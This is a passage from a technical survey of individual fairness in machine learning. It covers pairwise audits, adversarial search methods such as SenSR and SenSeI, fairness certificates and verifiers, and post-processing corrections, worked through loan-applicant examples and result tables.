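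The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but the time it takes to search for a set that is over the limit does. For very large collections, Kim and colleagues turn the search into another learning problem. They label each sampled pair with its outcome gap minus its distance, and a second program looks for a rule that picks out pairs with high labels. This is fast only if the program can learn the kind of sets in the collection. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can produce fair and nearly optimal predictions for every collection and every distance.

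Kim and colleagues prove that the number of answers can't be much smaller. It must grow at least in proportion to log |C|, or the predictions will be almost useless, so no fixed number of answers is enough to protect all large sets of pairs. Rothblum and Yona's standard does protect all groups that are large enough, but it requires the whole distance function. According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), their relaxation eases the computational problem of being fair to a large number of intersectional groups, such as black women.

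Metric multifairness, too, replaces a guarantee for each individual with one about averages. Kim and colleagues argue that no method can guarantee fairness for every pair from a small sample of distances, so the only alternative to a weaker guarantee is none. They add that a rich collection still prevents important kinds of discrimination that worried Dwork and colleagues, and that a regulator can make sure the sampled pairs include enough members of minorities. This is a good argument for using the method when experts have to supply the distances, but it is less convincing when a program can compute them, because the bank could then check B against C. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using both relaxations with a distance learned from human answers, which would make such checks possible.

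In later work, judges object to unfair predictions instead of specifying distances between people. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), an auditor looks at a group of people and their predictions and reports violations. In some versions the auditor needs to report only one violating pair, but still has to find it.

### Audits that sample comparisons

Recent audits differ in how they choose the pairs. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) studies models that perform several tasks at once and compares one person's prediction on one task with another person's prediction on a different task. It defines the share of violations and the mean excess as averages over the distribution the auditor samples from, so the auditor has to report that distribution with the score. For the five loan applicants, the share of violations rises from 20 to 67 per cent if the auditor draws only from the three pairs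 no more than 0.20 apart.

Other work uses fewer queries by choosing them more carefully, but it measures group fairness. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reveals one case at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. An audit of pairs could do the same, and if a fifth of pairs were violations, it would find one after five draws on average. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares people across groups to estimate the largest gap between group averages. When the classifier belongs to a known family of limited complexity, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, instead of 1/ε² as in Hoeffding's formula. Unlike the simple sampling calculation, the method also allows for a company that changes some of its answers to hide discrimination.

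Auditors of hiring software often invent similar people instead of searching for them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, one Black and one White, for 6,006 real job postings. The auditor makes the two candidates equivalent, so every pair tests whether similar people are treated alike. If the pairs were independent, this sample would be large enough to estimate the share of pairs treated differently to within about 0.009. But each posting was used for four pairs, so the true margin of error may be wider.

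Invented pairs can also mislead. In the main runs of *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the same candidate always came first, so a model's preference for whoever is listed first could look like a preference for a race or sex. The paper also reports a run with the order reversed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that changing a patient's gender also changes the wording, and that many harmless changes of wording can change a language model's output. Once they allowed for this, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent level. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

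A screener could also pass a test on equal pairs by ignoring qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) therefore adds pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified and counts how often the screener chooses that candidate.

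## Searching for each person's worst comparison

An unfair comparison can involve someone who isn't in the dataset. Suppose the bank's classifier gives an approval probability of 0.26 at position 0.24 on the credit scale and 0.49 at position 0.26. None of the five applicants is at 0.26, so checking all ten pairs doesn't show how abrupt the rise is. B's largest pair ratio in the data is 2.5, with C, but B's ratio with a possible applicant at 0.26 would be 0.24/0.06, or 4.

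An auditor can find that possible applicant by starting from B and searching for someone similar whom the classifier treats very differently. The usual method is a gradient search, which calculates how a small change in each feature would alter the outcome, takes a small step in the direction that alters it most, and repeats. Each person needs one search, so the number of searches grows with n instead of n². The work per step depends on the size of the classifier.

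On small datasets, searching can take longer than comparing every pair. For a neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple units called neurons) with 100 features and 100 neurons, one search step takes about 40,000 operations. At ten billion operations a second and 500 steps per person, searching from everyone in the Income dataset takes about a minute, while computing all the distances takes 14 seconds. Searching becomes faster at around 130,000 people. For a million people, it takes about 33 minutes, while computing the distances takes 4.2 hours. Searching saves much more time during training, because each update needs searches only for the small batch of people it uses. A batch of 100 people with 100 steps each takes 10,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset.

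### Moving people at a price

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced SenSR, a method that builds such a search into training. SenSR borrows from research on adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong.

SenSR needs a loss, a number that says how wrong a prediction is. For an applicant who repaid, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the approval probability. An imaginary auditor may change people's features but not their true outcomes, and tries to raise the average loss as far as possible. The average squared similarity distance that people move may not exceed a budget ε. A standard result in optimisation turns this into an easier problem, which is to choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

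λε + (1/n) Σ max over x of [loss(x, yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)²].

Here xᵢ is a person, yᵢ is their true outcome, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from xᵢ. Once λ is fixed, each person's search is independent of everyone else's, so the program never has to compare two people in the dataset.

The distance has the Mahalanobis form and gives zero weight to a set of sensitive directions, so changing a person's record along them adds no distance. For census records, Yurochkin and colleagues used race, sex and the combination of other features that best predicts sex as the sensitive directions.

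Suppose a bank's approval probability is 0.20 plus half the applicant's credit position, with another 0.20 for men. A man at position 0.60 who repaid has a probability of 0.70 and a loss of 0.36. Changing his sex carries no penalty and lowers the probability to 0.50, which raises the loss to 0.69. If λ is 10, the search also lowers his credit position by about 0.05, because this adds 0.05 to the loss and only 0.03 to the penalty. Lowering it further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The search ends at an imaginary woman with a position of 0.55, a probability of 0.47 and a loss of 0.75.

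Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of people.
2. Search for each person's worst variant at the current price.
3. Raise the price if the variants are further away on average than the budget allows, and lower it if they are closer.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss on the variants, giving each one the original person's true outcome.

In the example, step 4 teaches the classifier that the imaginary woman repaid, so her approval probability rises towards the man's.

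Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on a network that classifies words as positive or negative. People's names shouldn't affect the result, but the ordinary network scored typical Caucasian names 7.01 points higher than African-American ones on its internal scale. SenSR cut the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. This version learned its sensitive directions from a large list of New York baby names. Another version, which learned them from the 94 test names, cut the gap on those names to 0.11 but generalised worse. Its scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the version trained on baby names. An auditor should therefore test with comparisons that the developer did not use.

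One test on the Adult census data used two copies of each person, identical except that one was a husband and the other a wife. SenSR raised the share of pairs that received the same prediction from 84.8 per cent to 93.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else, fell from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent. A simpler method, removing the sensitive directions from the data before training, made predictions fully consistent across race and sex but raised husband–wife consistency only to 86.8 per cent.

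### Penalising the gap itself

SenSR looks for people on whom the classifier does badly, which mixes fairness with accuracy. A classifier that is equally wrong about two similar people treats them alike, but SenSR still tries to correct it. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, separate the two aims. SenSeI keeps the ordinary loss on the real people and adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for the outcome distance between each person and their worst variant. Its inner search maximises

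D(M(x), M(x′)) − λ d(x, x′),

so it needs no true outcomes. This is much closer to the Lipschitz condition, but the penalty limits only an average. If the largest average gap within the budget is 0.01, up to a tenth of people could still have someone within distance ε whose outcome differs from theirs by 0.10.

In one experiment, Yurochkin and Sun trained classifiers on BERT features to detect toxic comments. They swapped identity words, such as "gay" and "straight", and recorded how often a classifier gave all 50 variants of a comment the same label.

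| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Comments with the same verdict for all variants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| Random word swaps | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The table is weak evidence that searching helps. Penalising gaps for randomly swapped words did one percentage point worse than SenSeI, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, which was over four points. Searching is more useful when nobody can list the changes that should not matter, as with the Adult data, where Yurochkin and Sun saw no clear way to define the swaps.

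A decision tree's predictions change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) therefore uses a restricted version of the search on tree models.

### A ratio with a pass mark

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, turned the search into a statistical test. The auditor takes a sample of people, runs a gradient search from each one for a fixed number of steps, and computes

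loss on the variant / loss on the original person.

A ratio near 1 means the search found no similar person on whom the classifier does much worse. The ratio is about 2.1 for the man in the loan example, but only 1.08 for a woman at the same position who also repaid. Hers is lower because changing her sex would reduce the loss, so the search keeps her sex the same.

Maity and colleagues set the pass mark at 1.25. They adapted it from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which asks that each group's selection rate be at least four fifths of the highest group's. To allow for chance, the test subtracts a margin from the average ratio:

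test value = average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n.

If the test value is above 1.25, the auditor rejects the claim that the classifier is fair, with about a 5 per cent risk of doing so wrongly. For a sample of 50 such men and 50 such women, the average is 1.59 and the test value is 1.50, so the bank fails the test.

They applied the test to four classifiers trained on the Adult data, none of which used race or sex as an input. The gap in the table is the average of two differences between men and women, one in the rate of correct high-income predictions and the other in the rate of mistaken ones.

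| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Gap between the sexes | Test value | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.817 | 0.151 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed first | 0.825 | 0.147 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 0.800 | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 0.765 | 0.074 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

Training for group fairness almost eliminated the gap between men and women but worsened the value on the individual fairness test. On COMPAS, the same method slightly improved the value, but the classifier still failed the test every time. The auditors built their distance the same way SenSR built the one it used in training, which makes SenSR's success less surprising.

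The ratio also measures something different from the outcome distance. If a repayer's approval probability drops from 0.99 to 0.96, the loss quadruples, although the outcome distance is only 0.03. A larger drop, from 0.50 to 0.40, gives a ratio of 1.32. An auditor who cares about the chance of getting a loan should also report the gaps in probability.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The test controls the risk of wrongly rejecting a classifier however long the search runs, but it offers no general protection against missing an unfair one. The function that the gradient search tries to maximize usually has many local maxima, and the search may stop at a low one. On the Adult data, the unfair classifiers failed only after enough steps, so Maity and colleagues, who used 500 steps, recommend running the search for as long as computing resources allow. The search also needs access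 to the classifier's internal workings, so the test best suits a company's own investigators.

### Ratios that fall below 1

In their 2026 experiments with learned distances, Olson and colleagues trained networks with SenSeI and scored them with Maity and colleagues' ratio, without the statistical margin. On 13 of 14 datasets, the average ratio was between 0.996 and 1.013 under both the estimated and the true distance. On the other dataset, which covers crime in American communities, the ratios were 1.11 and 1.18.

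Thirteen of the 28 averages are below 1. A search that works properly shouldn't reduce the loss, because it could always stay where it started. The averages fall short by only 0.004 at most, but they suggest that the steps overshot or that the search was optimizing something other than the loss used in the ratio. Either fault would make the search more likely to miss unfair treatment, so these results may not be as excellent as they look.

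On one synthetic dataset, the average loss ratio was 1.0000 under the true distance, while the largest pair ratio in the data was 26.7. The network broke the Lipschitz condition with a multiplier of 1, but the average did not reflect this.

### Proving that no violation exists

To rule out violations, an auditor needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers every possible person in some region. Most research on certificates counts two people as similar only when their sensitive attributes are all that differ, and such pairs must get the same verdict. Under the Lipschitz condition, these pairs are at distance zero, and all other pairs are so far apart that the condition doesn't restrict them.

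An exact verifier makes two copies of the network and gives them the same features, except for the sensitive attributes. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, to check whether the two copies can produce different decisions. Any solution is a violating pair. If the solver proves no solution exists, the network is fair by this definition. The size of the dataset doesn't matter, because the solver works only with the network and the permitted range of each feature.

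The search is difficult because a common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise, which gives the solver two cases to consider for each neuron. Two copies of a network with 50 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can eliminate many combinations at once, but too many remain in large networks. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *FairQuant* that an earlier verifier, Fairify, could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons and often ran out of time after 30 minutes. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that earlier researchers who tried to verify 25 classifiers proved 19 unfair, left 6 undecided and certified none.

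Those 19 failures don't show how many real people a classifier would treat unfairly, because one violating pair anywhere in the permitted range is enough to cause a failure. The pair may also be absurd. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker et al., 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan.

FairQuant therefore estimates how much of the range is fair. For each region, it calculates intervals rather than exact outputs, finding the lowest and highest output the network could give to any man and to any woman. If both intervals lie on the same side of the cut-off, every man and woman in the region gets the same verdict. If not, the program splits the region and tries again. In one example, a network screens job applicants by interview score, from 1 to 5, and years of experience, from 0 to 5. This makes 30 pairs of otherwise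 identical men and women. After the first split, FairQuant certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5 as fair. After the next, it certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60 per cent.

FairQuant often finishes in seconds, but the percentage it reports is a share of all possible people, regardless of how likely each one is to apply. If most real applicants have scores of 1 or 2, a network certified for 60 per cent of possible people may not be certified for most real applicants.

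### Verification in 2025

Recent work has made verification more informative but has not removed the limit on size. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) measures how many clearly different outcomes one person could receive as their sensitive attributes vary, rather than giving only a yes or no. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) introduced PyFair, a tool that runs a network on an example, records which neurons are active, and uses a solver to search for a pair of people who would take a different path through the network. If PyFair exhausts every path without finding a violating pair, it proves that none exists. The paper identifies the rapid growth in the number of paths as the main obstacle and leaves Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to future work.

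Zhang and Sun verify a network's fairness at the start of training instead of the end. The network starts with near-zero random weights, and a verifier can easily prove it fair because it isn't yet accurate. To keep it fair through every later update, they protect the sensitive attributes with randomised response, a survey technique that hides people's true answers by randomly changing some of them. They prove that the fairness guarantee survives training, and report that the method is much faster than running a verifier throughout.

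All these guarantees depend on the narrow definition, which a developer can satisfy without a verifier by deleting the sensitive attributes from the inputs. The model's decisions can still depend on features that reveal those attributes, such as occupation or marital status. The ordinary network in Maity and colleagues' experiment did not receive race or sex as inputs and still failed the test in every run. A certificate that covers such indirect discrimination requires a richer similarity distance.

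### Replacing an ellipsoid with a box

Wicker and colleagues certify fairness under a Mahalanobis distance. Their basic certificate says that nobody within distance δ of a given person gets an outcome more than ε away from that person's. The people within δ form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which is awkward to pass through a network. So they enclose it in a box. If S is the inverse of the matrix K, the box extends from the person by

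δ√Sᵢᵢ

in each direction along feature i, where Sᵢᵢ is the i-th number on the diagonal of S. For the distance that divides years of residence by 50, δ = 0.05 gives a box of ±0.05 in credit position and ±2.5 years.

The program then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could take for anyone in the box. The gap between the highest and lowest outputs is the certificate. This takes about as much work as two ordinary predictions, so certifying n people takes about as much work as 2n predictions. With exact methods, the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

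The box makes the certificate looser because it includes people who aren't similar. With 20 features on equal scales, its corners are about 4.5 times as far away as δ, and the ball fills about a forty-millionth of its volume. The layer-by-layer calculation loosens the certificate further. Suppose one neuron adds an applicant's credit position to the score and another subtracts it. The true effect is always zero, but if the position can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the calculation allows the score to vary by 0.10 either way, because it treats the two neurons' inputs as if they could differ.

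A certificate around each known applicant does not cover future applicants, while one for every possible person must also cover implausible people, such as a three-year-old billionaire. Wicker and colleagues offer an intermediate guarantee, which bounds the average gap for the sample and for any population whose earthmover distance from it is at most γ. Because the bound applies to the average, one person can still have a large gap if others have small ones.

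The table shows their results for predicting high incomes from American census records, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 test subjects. Each network had two layers of 256 neurons.

| Training method | Accuracy | Certified average gap | Certified average gap if the population shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex removed from the inputs | 0.820 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Penalty on the individual certificates | 0.771 | 0.076 | 0.130 |
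| Penalty on the shifted certificate | 0.725 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

A certified gap of 0.895 is almost uninformative, since no gap can exceed 1. The true gap may be much smaller, so the bound doesn't show that SenSR is unfair. The result does show that an auditor can't expect to certify a network whose developer didn't train it for certification. Adding the certificate to the training objective makes the bound far smaller but lowers accuracy by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

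Sampling error also makes the smallest certificates less certain. Wicker and colleagues bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which for 1,000 people allows an error of about 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence, about as large as the certified gap of 0.042.

Earlier researchers needed up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors to train a certified network with 32 hidden neurons. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour each on a laptop. But their bounds loosened steadily as the networks grew, and they acknowledge that networks used in practice may be even larger.

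### Attacks on language models

Researchers are far from being able to produce certificates of this kind for today's large language models, so they test the models with attacks instead. In *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024), Li, Ma and colleagues start with two people who differ only in sensitive attributes. Their program, RIFair, makes the same changes to both people's other features. In text, it replaces words with near-synonyms. In one type of attack, it tries to keep the prediction correct for one person while making it wrong for the other.

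Before introducing RIFair, Li and colleagues compare how easily attacks can make seven models treat similar people differently. These attacks succeeded 8.6 per cent of the time against BERT and 52 per cent of the time against a plain Transformer. A model's resistance to ordinary errors did not reliably predict its fairness. Attacks meant to cause ordinary errors succeeded 99 per cent of the time against a simple neural network, the highest rate of the seven, but it ranked fifth for fairness, where attacks succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also show that someone could make a model look fairer or less fair than it is by replacing a small number of test cases with examples produced by fairness attacks.

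BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about the models employers might use now. Outside auditors usually can't see the gradients of commercial models. They can still swap names or sexes in a set of applications, but this tests only the comparisons they think of.

### Errors in the distance

Searches and certificates both give misleading results if the distance is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for SenSR when it uses a distance learned by their method FACE. Part of the error it allows is proportional to the error in the distance, and training the classifier on more people does not reduce that part.

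Maity and colleagues deliberately used a wrong distance in a simulation with one sensitive and one legitimate feature. The correct distance ignored the sensitive feature. When they tilted the ignored direction by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject classifiers that gave the legitimate feature a large weight, although its results still showed that a fair classifier gives the sensitive feature no weight.

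Certificates depend just as much on how features are scaled. If the bank leaves years of residence unscaled, a certificate with δ = 0.05 covers only pairs of people whose stays differ by 18 days or less. If the bank divides the years by 50, the certificate covers differences of up to two and a half years. Two banks could therefore publish the same δ and ε while promising their applicants very different protection.

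## Correcting predictions without a constraint for every pair

Once an auditor has found violations, someone has to remove them. Dwork and colleagues do this with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. For yes-or-no decisions, the unknowns are the approval probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The program is to minimise

(1/n) Σ [pᵢ × cost of approving i + (1 − pᵢ) × cost of refusing i]

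subject to

pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ d(i, j) and pⱼ − pᵢ ≤ d(i, j) for every pair,

with every pᵢ between 0 and 1. The bank sets the costs. Suppose everyone except A would repay and each wrong decision costs 1. One of the cheapest solutions gives A a probability of 0.80, B 0.90 and the other three 1. Its average cost is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for approving everybody.

### Solving it for five people and for 30,162

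A bank that wants to stay close to its present probabilities can minimise the largest change to anyone's probability instead. This is still a linear program, with one extra unknown for that largest change. The probabilities for B and C differ by 0.25 and may differ by only 0.10, so the gap has to shrink by 0.15. Splitting this equally raises B to 0.325 and lowers C to 0.425. A then has to rise to at least 0.225 to be within 0.20 of C. All ten pairs now pass, and the largest change is 0.075, the smallest possible. Lowering C alone by 0.15 gives a smaller total change (0.15 instead of 0.175), but one person's probability then changes by the full 0.15.

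The Income dataset has 454,858,041 pairs, so its program has 909,716,082 constraints, two per pair. The relative distance would require four per pair, one for each outcome in each direction. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) solved a similar problem, which minimises the squared changes, for 757 words and names. These form 286,146 pairs, and the solution took seven minutes. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of pairs, Income would take almost eight days.

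Dwork and colleagues also describe a version that drops the constraints between two groups, for when a regulator wants equal approval rates. It first matches each member of the minority to a random member of the majority, keeping the total distance small, and then solves the original program for the majority only. The Lipschitz condition holds for every pair within a group, but across groups only the average violation is limited. This version doesn't save work, because on Income, matching a racial minority of 4,229 people to the other 25,933 involves almost 110 million unknowns.

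Solving the linear program gives probabilities only for people already in the dataset. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending the solution to anyone else is a further problem.

### The exponential mechanism

Their faster alternative needs no solver. The exponential mechanism gives each person x a random stand-in y from the dataset, with probability

e^(−d(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of e^(−d(x, y)) over all y.

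The bank then treats x as it would have treated y, the randomly chosen stand-in. People near x are the most likely to be chosen, and x can be chosen too. This makes x's new approval probability a weighted average of everyone's old probabilities.

Two similar people get similar stand-ins because, by the triangle inequality, going through a third person never shortens a distance. If x and x′ are a distance s apart, their distances to any y differ by at most s, so the numerators differ by a factor of at most eˢ. Z also differs between them, by up to another factor of eˢ, so the formula guarantees only that the relative distance between their stand-in probabilities is at most 2s, twice what the Lipschitz condition allows. Dwork and colleagues state without proof that the mechanism satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the relative distance, but A and B violate it. They are 0.10 apart, and the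 relative distance between their stand-in probabilities is about 0.15. Replacing d with d/2 in the exponent makes the mechanism satisfy the condition.

With that correction, all ten pairs of applicants pass, but the bank can hardly tell the applicants apart. A's approval probability becomes 0.43 and E's 0.49. No two applicants are more than 0.80 apart, so even the person least similar to x gets about two thirds as much weight as x does as a stand-in for x.

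The mechanism works better when most people are many units apart. Dwork and colleagues measure the loss as the average distance between a person and their stand-in, and bound it using the doubling dimension, which is the smallest k such that 2ᵏ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line k is 1, because two half-length intervals cover an interval. On a plane k is about 2.8, because covering a disc takes seven half-size discs. If k is fixed and no two people are too close together, the average loss stays below a constant however large the dataset grows. But the constant rises at least exponentially with k and is never below 1, so the bound is useless for the five applicants. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because for every k of 2 or more there are datasets with doubling dimension proportional to k on which any mechanism of this kind that satisfies the condition has an average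 loss at least proportional to k.

Correcting one person's prediction requires n distances, so correcting everyone's still takes work proportional to n². On Income, this means computing about 910 million weights, which takes less than a minute at ten billion operations a second. Correcting a new applicant's prediction also requires n distances, and the condition then holds between the applicant and everyone else as long as the pool of stand-ins stays the same.

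To reduce the work, the bank can choose representatives so that everyone is within a distance ε of at least one, and treat each person like their nearest representative. This loosens the condition by 2ε. On the credit scale with ε = 0.05, ten representatives at 0.05, 0.15 and so on are enough for a million people, but the condition is loosened by 0.10, which is as large as the distance between B and C. With many features, people may be so far apart that nearly everyone has to be their own representative, which saves almost no work.

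### Shrinking every gap

There is a much simpler way to flatten the probabilities. Shah tests score compression, which moves every probability p towards one half:

new p = 0.5 + α(p − 0.5), with α between 0 and 1.

This multiplies every gap, and so every pair ratio, by α. If the largest ratio is 2.5, setting α to 0.4 makes every pair pass.

| Applicant | Bank | Smallest largest change | Exponential mechanism, corrected | Compression, α = 0.4 |
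|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

A new applicant needs only the formula, though their pair ratios are covered only if none was above 2.5 before compression.

On the COMPAS data, Shah's scorer broke the elicited tolerances for 22 per cent of the sampled pairs. Compression with α = 0.1 reduced this to zero without changing accuracy, because no score crossed one half. But the probabilities became much less informative. Their Brier score, the average squared error, rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 from giving everyone a score of one half. If the bank then applies a cut-off of 0.50, compression changes no decisions, so B is still refused and C is still approved.

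### Smoothing over a similarity graph

Petersen and colleagues argue that the linear program loses accuracy because it also restricts dissimilar people, and they correct only the gaps between similar ones. They start from a similarity graph. The edge between i and j has weight Wᵢⱼ = exp(−θd(i, j)²) if the two are within a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. If a human judge supplies the comparisons, the weight is 1 for similar people and 0 for everyone else. With the original predictions ŷ, the corrected predictions f minimise

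Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs and λ sets the strength of the correction. The second sum equals fᵀLf, where L is the graph Laplacian. This matrix has each person's total edge weight on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ everywhere else. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one line:

f = (I + λL)⁻¹ ŷ,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

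Suppose the graph joins A, B and C with weights of 1 and leaves D and E alone. With λ = 0.5, the predictions for A, B and C move to 0.27, 0.29 and 0.39, and all ten pairs meet the condition. With λ = 0.1, B and C are still 0.19 apart, which violates it. Because the second sum is a penalty rather than a constraint, the bank has to check the result or try several values of λ. The penalty also keeps pulling predictions together after they meet the condition. With λ = 0.5, A and C end up 0.12 apart, although the condition allows 0.20.

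Inverting the matrix takes about n³ steps, or about 46 minutes for Income and three years for a million people at the speed assumed above. The iterative version updates one person at a time:

fᵢ ← (ŷᵢ + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ fⱼ) / (1 + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ).

Petersen and colleagues found that ten rounds of updates were enough. Their program still searches all n people for each person's neighbours, so the amount of computation grows with n².

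| Predictions to correct | All-pairs constraints | Matrix inversion | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 422 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 7,870 | not run | 8.8 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 78,686 | not run | not run | 76 minutes |
| 235,842 | not run | not run | 3.4 hours |

The smallest test was a task Yurochkin and colleagues had used for SenSR, classifying words as positive or negative. Smoothing kept accuracy at 95 per cent, whereas a version of the all-pairs method reached 89.4 per cent. The smoothed predictions broke many of that version's limits, but almost all the violations were for pairs at least 6 apart, and none involved two names. That trade-off is sensible here, because giving "nice" and "ugly" very different scores wrongs nobody.

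In the larger tests, the researchers corrected the predictions of BERT models that predict people's occupations from their biographies or detect toxic comments. They measured consistency as the share of texts whose prediction stays the same when names and pronouns are swapped in the biographies, or identity words in the comments.

| Method | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency |
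|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| SenSeI, which retrains with a search | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

These figures probably overstate how much smoothing improves consistency. To measure consistency, Petersen and colleagues pooled the altered texts with the originals, and about 96 per cent of the toxicity pool were altered copies. The similarity distance largely ignores identity words, so a comment's nearest neighbours would usually be its own 50 variants, and smoothing made their predictions more similar. In practice, a comment arrives without its variants, and its neighbours are other people's comments.

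The theoretical guarantee is an average over neighbours, so a few people can still sit where the predictions change abruptly. As the dataset grows and the neighbourhoods shrink at a suitable rate, the penalty approaches the average squared steepness of the predictions. The ordinary Laplacian gives more weight to crowded regions, which leaves unusual people with less protection. A normalised version weights all regions equally. In the word test, the normalised version produced a smaller gap between predictions for typical Caucasian and African-American names, while the ordinary version made predictions for names as a whole more alike. The two versions hardly differed on biographies or comments.

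For a new applicant, the program updates their prediction once and leaves everybody else's fixed. One update may not bring their prediction close enough to those of similar people. Suppose someone applies at position 0.25 and the bank's classifier gives them 0.90. With λ = 0.5 and edges to A, B and C, the update lowers this to 0.55, which is still 0.26 above B's prediction, although B's position is only 0.05 away.

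Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, handle new people by adjusting the model itself. They train a logistic regression with a Laplacian penalty, then fine-tune it on the new people's features using only the penalty, because their true outcomes aren't known yet. The penalty is lowest when everyone gets the same prediction, so fine-tuning for too long would erase the differences the model learned.

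On 1,000 German credit records, their method performed about as well as an earlier one that needs the new data during training. They also found that consistency under swaps of sex or age can mislead, because an ordinary logistic regression sometimes scored as high as the corrected models. They therefore counted how many more similar people with different true outcomes got the same prediction because of the penalty, and found only a small gain.

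### Adding the penalty during training

A penalty applied during training changes the classifier, so new applicants need no separate correction. In October 2026, Zhao and Ng proposed adding

λ × (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − weighted average of the predictions for xᵢ's neighbours)²

to the ordinary training loss. The quantity in brackets is the residual that they also use to score individuals. The Laplacian penalty, by contrast, squares the gap between each pair of neighbours.

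The two penalties treat gradual changes differently. Suppose 101 people are evenly spaced along the credit scale. Their approval probability is 0 up to position 0.40, rises steadily to 1 at 0.60, and stays there. If each person's neighbours are the people immediately next to them, all 20 adjacent pairs on the slope have a pair ratio of 5, and the pairwise penalty counts all 20 gaps. But only the two people at the ends of the slope have a residual above zero, because everyone between them has a probability equal to the average of their neighbours' probabilities. The neighbourhood penalty therefore preserves steady trends, which helps accuracy but can leave steep ones in place.

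Zhao and Ng tested their penalty on seven datasets of 432 to 46,447 people, covering income, reoffending, salaries, medical charges and survival. For the Adult results in the table, they chose λ so that the share of people with residuals above 0.005 was close to SenSeI's.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Residual above 0.005 | Residual above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
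| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Pairwise Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Neighbourhood penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |

The neighbourhood and pairwise penalties have almost the same results in the table, even though its fairness measure is the quantity that the neighbourhood penalty minimises. Zhao and Ng report a clearer difference in the regression tasks, where the pairwise penalty sometimes reduced residuals further but often reduced accuracy more.

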